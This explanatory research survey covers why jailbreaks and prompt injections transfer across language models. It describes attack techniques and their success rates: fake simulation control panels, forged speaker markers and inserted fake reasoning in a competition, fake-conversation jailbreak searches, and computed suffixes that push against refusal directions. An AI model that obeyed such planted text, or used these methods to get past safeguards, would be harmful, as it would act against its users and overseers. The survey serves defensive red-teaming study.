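Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked in many places with only small changes. They used a program to turn each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked attacks whose numbers were very similar. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, which succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models.

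These attacks told the agent that it was in a simulation and presented a fake control panel for the simulation. The agent then tended to treat the planted instructions as orders from whoever was running the simulation. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a weakness in something the models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions.

One participant wrote all 63 attacks, changing a few words for each scenario. The group is therefore evidence that one person's idea worked widely, but not that many people discovered the same flaw. It also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the grouping left out the failures. A smaller group of 19 attacks, written by nine people, also worked on nine models, though in only three scenarios. These attacks began with harmless material, such as a job application, and then switched to commands. The nine people may have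 found the method separately or may all have known it already.

"Ordinary language" is a loose description of some of these attacks. Many participants imitated the markers that separate speakers in a model's input, or inserted invented messages from the user and the assistant. Attacks using either method succeeded about 30% of the time in the transfer test. Attacks that inserted fake reasoning, as if the model had already decided to comply, had the highest success rate in the competition but transferred slightly less well, at 27%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be because models expect their reasoning in different formats. The differences are small, and a typical attempt combined about four methods, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one.

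### How the competition may exaggerate transfer

Competition participants could switch between models whenever they liked, see what worked, and reuse it. In an ideal transfer experiment, they would instead develop an attack on one model without access to any other. Successes on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time participants discovered widely effective templates.

The "source" of an attack in the matrix is therefore the model it succeeded on, which may not be the model it was developed on. If a participant perfected an attack on Gemini and then found that it also broke Opus, the matrix would list it under Opus and count its later success on Gemini as transfer from Opus to Gemini. This could produce some of the asymmetry, because people trying to break the hardest model had good reason to start with attacks that had worked elsewhere. The organizers removed duplicate attacks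 only within the same model and scenario, so the same text could also appear under two sources.

The Opus row also has only 44 attacks, so a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points in either direction, even if the attacks are independent. They probably aren't, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The gap between Opus and Qwen as sources is too large to be due to chance, but the range of 44% to 81% could easily shift in another competition.

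Other features of the design affect how often attacks succeed at all. Participants could read the whole conversation before the planted text and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker who emails a stranger's assistant usually knows neither. The organizers also turned off the reasoning step in most models that have one and asked companies to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. The lack of filters makes the transfer results easier to interpret than those from many tests on closed services.

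### Programs that search for readable attacks

A program can remove one of these problems, because its user decides which models it has access to. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for readable jailbreaks without using a model's weights. A language model writes a fake conversation that leads up to a harmful request, in which an assistant appears to have been cooperating. The target model receives the whole conversation at once and writes the next reply. A judge model scores that reply from 0, for a refusal, to 5, for a detailed guide that a novice could follow, and explains the score. The first model uses this feedback to improve the conversation, with up to 100 attempts per request.

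Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues ran the search on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with 50 harmful requests. They took 40 conversations that received the top score and sent them unchanged to five closed models. In the table, a score of 4 or 5 is a success. A 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow with a little more research.

| Target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 | Complete refusals, out of 40 |
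| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 27.5% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25 |

OpenAI made both GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, which might partly explain why the attacks succeeded on GPT-5. But they worked equally often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so a shared developer can't be the whole explanation. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the much lower rates on the two Claude models to Anthropic's safety training. They may well be right, although outsiders can't rule out that a filter on the closed service blocked some attacks. The results for Opus and Sonnet differ by a single attack.

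The success rates may be too high. The search attacked gpt-oss-120B and also used it as the judge, keeping the conversations it scored highest. This favors conversations whose answers the judge tends to overrate, and the same judge then scored the closed models' answers. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues leave checks by people or by several judges to future work.

Some of the effect may also come from milder requests. None of the original requests succeeded when sent directly to gpt-oss-120B. When the researchers sent only the last message of each fake conversation, in which the program had reworded the request, the model's answers scored 4 or 5 on 48% of them. This rose to 72% when the whole conversation was pasted into one message, and to 90% when it was presented as separate turns. The rewording alone was therefore enough for about half of the success on gpt-oss-120B, the source model. Without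 the same comparison on GPT-5, it is hard to tell how much of the 70% there depends on the fake conversation.

The same team also tested transfer among four open models, running the search separately on each. Here the source model of each attack is known, because no participant could carry ideas from one model to another. The figures again count scores of 4 or 5.

| Source | On Qwen3-8B | On Llama 3.1 70B | On gpt-oss-20B | On gpt-oss-120B |
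| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |

The models are listed from weakest to strongest by their average resistance to five kinds of attack. In all six pairs, attacks transferred better from the stronger model to the weaker one. Size doesn't predict the direction nearly as well. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than gpt-oss-20B but easier to break. Attacks found on Llama worked on gpt-oss-20B 8% of the time, while attacks found on gpt-oss-20B worked on Llama 70% of the time. Participants moving between models therefore can't fully explain the asymmetry in the competition.

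A single scale of strength doesn't explain everything in this table. Attacks found on gpt-oss-120B worked on 72% of tries on the smaller gpt-oss model but only 46% on Llama, although Llama is easier to break on average. The two gpt-oss models seem to share some weaknesses that Llama doesn't have.

An attacker can also reuse the model that writes the attacks. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra. With ten tries per case, it also succeeded in 21.8% to 95.4% of cases on six models it had not been trained against.

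### The contrast with computed strings

Readable attacks can transfer from an open model to some recent closed ones. The fake conversations found on gpt-oss-120B worked on GPT-5 70% of the time, whereas the strings that Hofer and colleagues computed on Qwen3-4B worked on it less than 2% of the time. But these experiments differ in almost every respect. The first tested jailbreaks, used a large source model and had a language model judge the results. The second tested prompt injections, used a small source model and checked the agent's actions.

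In a closer comparison, the competition and Hofer and colleagues each tested prompt injections from an open Qwen model on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks written by people succeeded 1% of the time, and computed ones less than 2%. The comparison isn't exact, because Qwen3 VL is far larger than Qwen3-4B and the competition also required the agent to hide what it had done. Still, ordinary language gave no visible advantage when the source was easy to break and the target was one of the most robust models. The advantage appears on weaker targets, and with attacks that have already beaten a strong model.

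The gap between the two kinds of attack may have grown because computed strings now transfer less well between models. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast episode with Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, links this decline to the growing differences between companies' private training methods. A string that exploits one model's exact weights is unlikely to work on a model trained differently. A false claim about who is giving the orders can still work, because every model has to work out from the text whose instructions to follow.

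Readable attacks are also harder to filter. Boreiko and colleagues' filter for unusual token pairs would probably not block a well-written email. A developer could check for forged markers and other suspicious formatting, but catching attacks without these signs would require recognizing what the attacker is trying to do.

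## Why can one prompt mislead models that were trained separately?

Some adversarial prompts work on several language models, and two research teams have tried to explain why. Transfer is surprising because developers start training each model from random weights. There is no reason to expect models from different companies to store the same information in the same place, so a prompt that exploits the exact weights of one model should do nothing to another. One team compares what models do with the same input, and the other compares how models arrange inputs in their representations, the lists of numbers that encode the input at each layer.

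### Changing the input and changing the internal code

A user who rewords a request changes the model's input. Someone who has the weights can also change the model's internal representation, the numbers it computes as it runs. Gupta and colleagues argue that attacks on the input can transfer between models, but attacks on the representation can transfer only if the models encode things in the same way. They prove this for a simplified pair of networks.

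The first network turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*), a list of *H* numbers. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If *w* is the list of weights, the output is

*w* · φ(*x*)

The second network gives the same output for every input but mixes the numbers in its representation differently. Its representation is *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*), where *Q* is an invertible matrix that describes the mixing, and its weights are *Q*ᵀ*w*, which cancel the mixing.

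If an attacker changes the input by δ, both networks output *w* · φ(*x* + δ), so the attack harms them equally. If the attacker adds δ to the representation instead, the first network's output changes by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · (*Q*δ), which is usually a different amount. For example, if the first network bases its answer on the number in slot 1 and the second keeps that number in slot 2, adding 1 to slot 1 in both networks changes only the first network's answer.

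To estimate how much harm carries over, Gupta and colleagues assume that *Q* is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. An attacker who can only make a change of limited size does the most damage to the first network by pushing in the direction of *w*. The fraction of the harm that reaches the second network, *R*, is then the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so *R* is close to zero. Half the time it is negative, which means that the change pushes the second network the opposite way. Ignoring the sign, its average size is

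average |*R*| ≈ √(2 / (π*H*))

For *H* = 4096, a common value for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this average is about 1.2%. Quadrupling *H* only halves the average, so it falls much more slowly than the exponential decline in harm that Gupta and colleagues describe. The chance of a large carry-over does fall exponentially with *H*. At *H* = 4096, the chance that |*R*| reaches 10% is less than three in a billion.

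The perfect transfer of input attacks follows from the assumption that the two networks compute the same function. Real models don't compute the same function, and the injections computed on Qwen3-4B worked less well on GPT-5. Gupta and colleagues apply the result to real models by arguing that networks trained on similar data for similar goals learn similar functions. That is plausible for ordinary inputs, but adversarial prompts are often strange inputs that no developer trained on, and models could easily respond to them differently. So the derivation shows that a different internal code doesn't prevent a text attack from transferring, but it can't be used to predict how often text attacks will transfer.

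### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting point. They computed a single alteration that would make the classifiers mistake pictures of one kind of object for another. Altering the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the source, or slightly worse. Altering the internal representation worked far less well on the others. Changes to the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much at that layer. Because the classifiers were so similar, they came close to the identical functions assumed in the proof. The experiment is therefore a good check on the mathematics but weaker evidence about models from different companies.

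For language models, the researchers used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of lists of numbers that the model receives in place of the lists that represent words, so it usually doesn't correspond to any text a person could type. The researchers computed soft prompts of 80 lists on each of eight models and tested them on other models that use lists of the same length. Almost none made the other models more harmful.

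The soft prompts' failure to transfer is less informative than it looks, because it was nearly inevitable. Different developers' models assign unrelated numbers to the same word, so a soft prompt copied from one is close to noise for another. Soft prompts also varied greatly from run to run even on their source models, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation.

A follow-up experiment is more convincing because it made the attacks transfer. The researchers continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 related versions. Soft prompts computed on one version consistently worked on others, often as well as on the original one. To measure how closely two models' representations aligned, the researchers gave both models the same texts and calculated the average cosine similarity, which was above 0.9 for every pair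 of related versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

Gupta and colleagues developed their account to explain why jailbreak images rarely transfer between vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*, had computed images that jailbroke such models, but the images hardly ever worked on any other model, even when they were computed using eight models at once. This was puzzling because altered images fool separately trained classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models.

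Many vision-language models join an existing image encoder to an existing language model with a projector, which converts the encoder's output into the kind of numbers the language model normally receives for words. Developers train a new projector for each combination, and Gupta and colleagues found that no two models represented the same image similarly just after this step. Once it enters the language model, a picture is therefore more like a soft prompt than like text.

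One experiment computed text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others, without any image. Some suffixes worked on up to 100% of the requests to a new model, but the same suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. Suffixes tended to succeed more often when the source and target models contained the same language model, while the choice of image encoder seemed to make little difference. A second experiment skipped the encoder and projector, computed the attack directly on the numbers that enter the language model, and inserted it at the same point in other models. Those attacks did transfer, which suggests that the projector had been the obstacle to transfer.

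An image is an input, so the simple version of the rule predicts that image jailbreaks should transfer. Gupta and colleagues explain why they don't by treating images as attacks on the representation. The second test gives an independent reason for this treatment, which would otherwise seem chosen to fit the facts. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work, states the condition more precisely. The same change to an image becomes nearly perpendicular changes in different models, and aligning their codes restores transfer. The paper also suggests that mismatched connections between parts of a system could serve as a natural defense.

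Such a defense would have gaps. Gupta and colleagues cite other studies whose images did transfer between vision-language models. Some of those images had a meaning that a person could see, and others were designed to produce one particular output or generally toxic text. The images that failed to transfer were designed to make a model obey any harmful request.

### Measuring whether two models are similar

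Angell, Brinkmann and He propose that jailbreaks transfer because models represent text in similar ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), the published version of their 2025 study, tests 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The attacks came from an existing collection that applies 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts.

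Comparing two models number by number would be pointless, since their lists have different lengths and slot 1 means something different in each. Angell and colleagues instead compare which prompts each model places close together. They give a model 10,000 harmless prompts and record its representation at the end of each one, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they find the 100 others with the closest representations. A question about baking bread might have mostly cooking questions as its neighbors. They do the same with the second model and calculate

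similarity = neighbor links found in both models / neighbor links found in either model

If the two models share an average of 50 of 100 neighbors per prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Unrelated lists would share about one neighbor, for a similarity of about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5, which corresponds to 67 shared neighbors.

The other factor is the strength of an attack, which is its average score on the first model. The researchers checked how well strength predicts success on a second model. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that breaks the second model is stronger on the first than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on the second. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

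No pair of highly similar models had a low score on this measure. Dissimilar pairs varied widely, and some scored high. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the scores rose fairly steadily with similarity, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the relationship is stronger in larger models. But only six of the 20 models are that large, giving 15 pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so models from the same family could account for much of the trend.

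The measure also doesn't give the share of attacks that transfer. Two models could each resist 99% of the prompts and still score close to 1 if the same few prompts broke both. Nobody developed these 10,329 prompts using any of the 20 models, except any that appeared in the work behind the collection. The "source" is the model whose results the researchers used for prediction. The experiment therefore shows that similar models tend to have correlated failures, but it provides little evidence about attacks tuned to one model.

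Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks transfer better from resistant models to weaker ones than the other way around. The strength of the attacks may explain part of this difference.

### Training one model to resemble another

A correlation across 20 models could come from something else that similar models have in common. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to raise similarity deliberately, through distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the answers of another (the teacher). They used three pairs from different families:

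| Teacher | Student | Change in similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | +0.10 to 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |

In the last pair, the average number of shared neighbors rose from about 44 to 59 out of 100. The teacher answered 52,000 requests, all of them harmless. An attacker is unlikely to be banned from a closed service for sending such requests.

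After the training, attacks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. This was true of both the existing collection of attacks and the new suffixes that the researchers computed on the students. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) described the gains as marginal for the smallest models and larger for the bigger ones. For computed suffixes, the transfer rate rose by almost half in the middle-sized pair and by more in the largest. Because there was only one pair at each size, the effect of size cannot be separated from the choice of models.

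The experiment is the best evidence that similarity causes transfer, but the students were trained on refusals as well as harmless answers. Ordinary further training tends to destroy a model's refusals, and Angell said a student trained only on the harmless answers stopped refusing altogether. To prevent this, the researchers added 5,120 examples of the student's own refusals of harmful requests. This extra training could have made the student harder to break. Attacks that succeed on harder models usually transfer better, as the competitions and the automated search on open models showed, so some of the gain in transfer might not come from similarity.

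Selecting only the attacks that are strong on the student creates a related problem. One persona attack, which casts the model as an amoral character in a story, scored almost 0.9 out of 1 on Qwen 2.5 7B but worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse this attack too. When attacks like this drop out of the selection, the measured transfer rate can rise even if attacking the student uncovers no new weakness in the teacher. An attacker would still benefit from knowing which attacks to discard. Researchers could train a student on a third model's answers and check whether transfer to the original teacher rises just as much. This would help show how much of the effect depends on the student resembling that particular teacher.

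In the same talk, a listener objected that the similarity measure would miss the difference that matters most. A Llama model just before refusal training and the same model just after it would represent harmless prompts almost identically, but only the second would refuse harmful requests. Angell replied that a correlation based only on harmless prompts is stronger evidence for a general link, but accepted that someone could construct a counterexample. All 20 models had some safety training, so the study includes no pair like the listener's. The link could be much weaker between models whose safety training differs greatly.

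That would include many pairs in which the source model is open and the target is closed, but Angell and colleagues tested only open models. Outsiders can't calculate the measure for a closed model because it requires access to the model's representations.

### Persona attacks and ciphers

Persona jailbreaks, which give the model a role or a respectable reason to answer, transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the request by encoding it or removing letters. Angell, Brinkmann and He conclude that attacks in natural language exploit representations of meaning that models largely share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

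Cipher attacks can also fail because the model can't decode the request. In an example from Angell, a model misunderstood a request, written without vowels, for malicious software and explained an ordinary way to log in to a remote computer. A judge would correctly count that as a failed attack, but the model's safety training didn't cause the failure. If large models can read a cipher and small ones can't, the attack will transfer poorly between them however similar their weaknesses are. Part of the advantage of persona attacks may therefore be that they are easy to read. Comparing only models that can decode harmless messages in the same cipher would remove this effect.

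### How the two accounts fit together

Gupta and colleagues found that independently developed models have almost unrelated codes, with an average cosine below 0.05. Angell and colleagues attribute transfer to similarity between models' representations. These results are compatible because the two groups measured different things.

Rotating all of a model's representations changes their numbers but not the distances between prompts. Each prompt keeps the same 100 neighbors, so the rotated model has a similarity of 1 to the original by Angell and colleagues' measure. Yet by Gupta and colleagues' calculation, an attack on the original's representation would keep only about 1.2% of its effect on the rotated model at *H* = 4096. Their data show the same contrast. Along with the cosine, they calculated centered kernel alignment, which ignores rotation, and some pairs of independently developed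 models scored as high as 0.99 on it.

The difference in codes doesn't stop text attacks from transferring, because each model encodes the text itself. If a change in wording moves the first model's representation by *d*, it moves the rotated model's by *Q*⁻¹*d*, which has the same effect there. A soft prompt skips the encoding step, so the attacker would have to know *Q* and apply the rotation themselves.

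The accounts differ on what matters for text. For Gupta and colleagues, what matters is whether two models respond to inputs in the same way, whatever their representations look like. Their proof allows *Q* to stretch the representation as well as rotate it. Stretching changes which prompts are neighbors, so two models with identical behavior could have a low similarity score and still be vulnerable to all the same attacks. This might be one reason some dissimilar pairs in the 20-model study shared so many weaknesses. In the listener's example, the representations are similar but the behavior differs, so a similarity score would wrongly predict transfer. Similar representations are probably best seen as a sign that two models will behave alike, which is often reliable but can fail in both directions.

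Gupta and colleagues also suggest that attacks on representations may become more transferable. They cite the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which models become more alike internally as they grow, even when they train on different data. The neighbor measure that Angell and colleagues use comes from the research behind that hypothesis. Because the measure ignores rotation, greater similarity by this measure wouldn't by itself make soft prompts or jailbreak images work across models. The attacker would also need a way to translate one model's representations into the other's.

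### What makes a computed suffix transfer

Computed suffixes are text, but a search program tunes them to one model's weights, so it is unclear from either account how well they should transfer. Two studies examine what a suffix does inside a model.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, use a model's refusal direction, which is its average representation of harmful prompts minus its average representation of harmless ones. Earlier research had found that adding this direction to a representation makes a model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it suppresses refusals. Ball and colleagues define a suffix's push as the amount by which it moves a request back along this direction:

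push = (request · refusal direction) − (request with suffix · refusal direction)

Researchers computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried them on the other requests. On all four models, a suffix was more likely to succeed the further it pushed the model's representation of the request away from the refusal direction. An increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and by between 21 and 37 on the other models, with the other measured features held at their averages. On Vicuna-13B, how strongly the representation of the request without the suffix pointed in the refusal direction mattered even more. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the one the suffix was computed for explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

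Those results concern universality, since each suffix was tested only on the model it came from. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues analyzed only Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Suffixes with higher push were also more likely to transfer from Llama to Qwen, with the odds about 4 times higher per standard deviation of push. From Qwen to Llama they found no significant predictors, probably because so few suffixes worked. Llama is the harder of the two to break, so this matches the asymmetry found with readable attacks.

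To test whether push contributes to success, the researchers changed the search on Llama to favor it. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell to about 1% when they favored push too heavily. So push seems to have some causal effect, though a small one in this test. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) used a direction extracted from one class of jailbreaks to weaken other classes, which also suggests a common mechanism. If many models use a similar direction to refuse, attacks that push against it in one model could plausibly do so in another.

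Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, examine why adversarial suffixes fail to transfer. They removed each part of a prompt in turn and measured the change in the intent the model inferred. On Llama 2 7B, the source model, a suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect and drew attention away from the harmful words in the request. On Llama 2 13B, its share was 35%, and the harmful words regained some of their influence. Swapping the two halves of the suffix reduced its share on Llama 2 7B from 63% to 40%, so the effect depends on the order of the tokens. Lin and colleagues conclude that the search for a suffix overfits the source model.

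They also computed suffixes on Llama 2 7B for 520 harmful requests and tried them on other models. They did the same with readable prompts that a language model had written and revised. The table gives the share of answers that contained no stock refusal phrase, followed by GPT-3.5's average harmfulness rating, from 1 to 5.

| Target | Computed suffix | Readable prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% (1.05) | 56.2% (1.52) |
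| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% (1.05) | 67.3% (2.42) |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% (3.23) | 79.6% (1.89) |
| Mixtral | 96.1% (3.24) | 81.8% (2.29) |

The readable prompts avoided refusals more consistently, but their low ratings suggest that many of the answers were of little use to an attacker. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the difference between the two methods. In Lin and colleagues' example, the readable text's share of the effect also dropped from 67% to 43% between the two Llama 2 models, even though readable prompts got past refusals on the larger model far more often.

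Similarity alone doesn't easily explain the suffix results either. The two Llama 2 models share a developer and a design, yet almost nothing transferred from the smaller to the larger, while the same method succeeded on Vicuna and on Mistral's Mixtral. The target's resistance seems to have mattered more than its resemblance to the source. Some of the success on Vicuna may not be due to the suffixes, since Vicuna also answers some unaltered requests.

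## Which shared ingredient matters most: data, architecture or training method?

Two companies' models may fail on the same prompt because they learned from much of the same web text, because they share the basic design that nearly all models use, or because their developers taught them to refuse in similar ways. Commercial models usually share all three to some degree, so comparing them can't show which one matters. Experiments on small models give clearer answers because researchers can control how those models are trained. They suggest that the choice of pre-training data matters less than one might expect, that chance matters a lot, and that the effect of safety training depends on the kind of jailbreak.

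### Overlapping data

The argument for data comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues slightly altered pictures so that a classifier mistook them for something else, then relabeled each picture to match the mistake. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still recognized up to 63% of ordinary photographs in a test with ten categories. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help predict the label, although people can't see them and an attacker can easily change them. Classifiers trained separately on similar data would learn many of the same fragile patterns, so an image altered to change those patterns would fool them all.

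Language models could share fragile patterns in the same way, since much of their pre-training text comes from the public web. But an image classifier learns its labels from the data that contains the fragile patterns, whereas a language model mostly learns to refuse later, from a much smaller set of examples. Shared web text might explain why two models understand a role-play in the same way, but it doesn't directly explain why both stop refusing.

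If training data determined which jailbreaks work, two models trained on the same data should fail on the same prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. The researchers used 25 sets of pre-training data that differed in sources, filtering and mixture, and did three pre-training runs on each set. The three runs differed only in their seed, a number that determines the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. The researchers then made two versions of each of the 75 resulting models, using the same safety training but with the examples in a different order.

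Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier identified the refusals. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two models' non-refusal rates across the prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 means that the rates rise and fall together perfectly.

| What the two models share, besides safety training | Correlation, all jailbreaks | Correlation with general strength removed | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
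| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training run and data | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

Repeating the pre-training on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 sets of data.

Some jailbreak templates are strong against all of these models, and some requests are hard for any of them to refuse. Both effects raise the overall correlations. Chang and colleagues estimated them for 1,212 prompts that combine a known template with a known request, then subtracted them to isolate the effect of the particular combination. The middle column shows the correlations for what remains. The correlation was still almost perfect between two models from the same run, but much lower between two runs on the same data. Models seem to share a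 rough ranking of attacks from weak to strong, while many of the details are specific to one run.

The last column counts a jailbreak as reliable if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. About 22% of the prompts are reliable on a typical model. Of the prompts that are reliable on one model, 58.7% are also reliable on a model with different data and a different run, so failures are strongly correlated even between models that share neither.

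The seed explains little of the difference between runs. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, the three models correlated with one another at only 0.844 on average. Processors can produce slightly different results from the same calculations, and these differences can grow during training. Two companies that used the same data and methods could therefore produce models that fail on noticeably different prompts.

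Data could still be a cause of transfer. Several of the 25 sets, including C4, FineWeb, Falcon and DCLM, consist largely of pages from the same web archive, Common Crawl, so training on a different set often means training on a different selection from the same archive. Models trained on one heavily filtered set, made from the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational, correlated at 0.794 with each other across runs but only 0.647 with models trained on the other sets. Data that differed even more might have a larger effect.

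Data also seemed to affect how often the models failed, as opposed to which prompts they failed on. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in average non-refusal rates (uncertainty range 12% to 70%), but only 23% when a second classifier was used. The first classifier also missed many refusals. It counted 53% of the answers as non-refusals, while a check against human labels put the true figure near 28%. Two of the researchers also labeled answers from four models by hand, and those labels still agreed more closely within a run than between runs.

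### Models trained on other models' answers

One model's answers can become training data for another, which is a more specific overlap than shared web text. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which might explain why adversarial suffixes computed on Vicuna transferred to GPT-3.5 in 2023. But the suffixes worked almost as well on Google's PaLM-2, whose answers Vicuna had not been trained on, so both targets may simply have been easy to break.

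The controlled distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues is better evidence that copying another model's answers can increase transfer. They also distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into a 3-billion-parameter one from the same family, which barely changed how similar the two were. They attribute this to developers often distilling small models from larger ones in the same family, or training both on the same data, which left little similarity to gain. It is therefore hard to say why an attack transfers between one company's models, since they may share data, design, safety training and ancestry.

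Distillation between companies became a political issue in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of collecting nearly 29 million more between April and June, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Alibaba did not respond when Chen and Zhang (2026) requested comment for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

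In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They write, for example, that Moonshot used answers from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some of the details can't be right, because the agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models it copied.

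If the accusations are broadly true, several leading open models were trained partly on the output of the closed models that an attacker would want to break. Angell and colleagues raised similarity with 52,000 harmless answers, and 29 million exchanges is more than 500 times as many. The comparison is rough because a large model also learns from much other text, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how many Alibaba used for training.

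Distillation could also make an open model a worse source of attacks. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lose most of the original's safeguards, and attacks found on easily broken models tend to transfer poorly to robust ones. For example, attacks found on Qwen3 VL transferred poorly to Claude Opus 4.5. But that Qwen model came out in September 2025, and the US agencies date Alibaba's copying of Claude to late 2025, so the model may have been trained on few or none of Claude's answers. A better test would compare a later Qwen model with an otherwise identical version trained without Claude's answers, but only Alibaba could produce that version.

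### Architecture

Nearly all the models in these studies are transformers, which process each token by using a mechanism called attention to draw information directly from earlier tokens. If attention had a weakness that attackers could exploit, most language models would share it. But because the architecture hardly varies between models, it can't explain why an attack transfers to one and not another.

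A few models use designs other than the transformer. State-space models, such as Falcon-Mamba, keep a running summary of the text and update it with each token. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) examined whether such models refuse the same way transformers do. They mapped one model's refusal direction into another model's representations. Removing the mapped direction made the second model comply with harmful requests about as often as removing its own direction did. This worked between transformers and state-space models, and more weakly on RWKV-6, which has a different recurrent design.

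Bosco and Srinivasan also used a pure rotation, because a flexible mapping could create the direction it was supposed to find. A detector of harmful prompts trained on one model still worked after the rotation. When they calculated the rotation from mismatched prompts, the detector did no better than chance.

Prefix injection, a familiar attack that pushes a model to begin its answer agreeably, also succeeded on Falcon-Mamba 98% of the time before the researchers added a defense. A model can therefore have this weakness without an attention mechanism. Architecture may still matter, because the models came from different developers and differed in data and safety training as well. The experiment didn't measure whether jailbreaks developed on a transformer work as often on a state-space model as on another transformer.

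To test this properly, researchers would train both designs on the same data, with the same safety training, until the models were about equally capable. They would need several runs of each design, because Chang and colleagues found large differences between runs of a single design. They could then compare transfer between designs with transfer between runs of the same design. Any further drop in transfer between designs would be the effect of architecture.

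### Similar safety training

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes two weaknesses that similar safety training could leave in many models. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make these aims conflict. For example, a user can tell the model to begin its answer by agreeing enthusiastically. If the model does so, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation.

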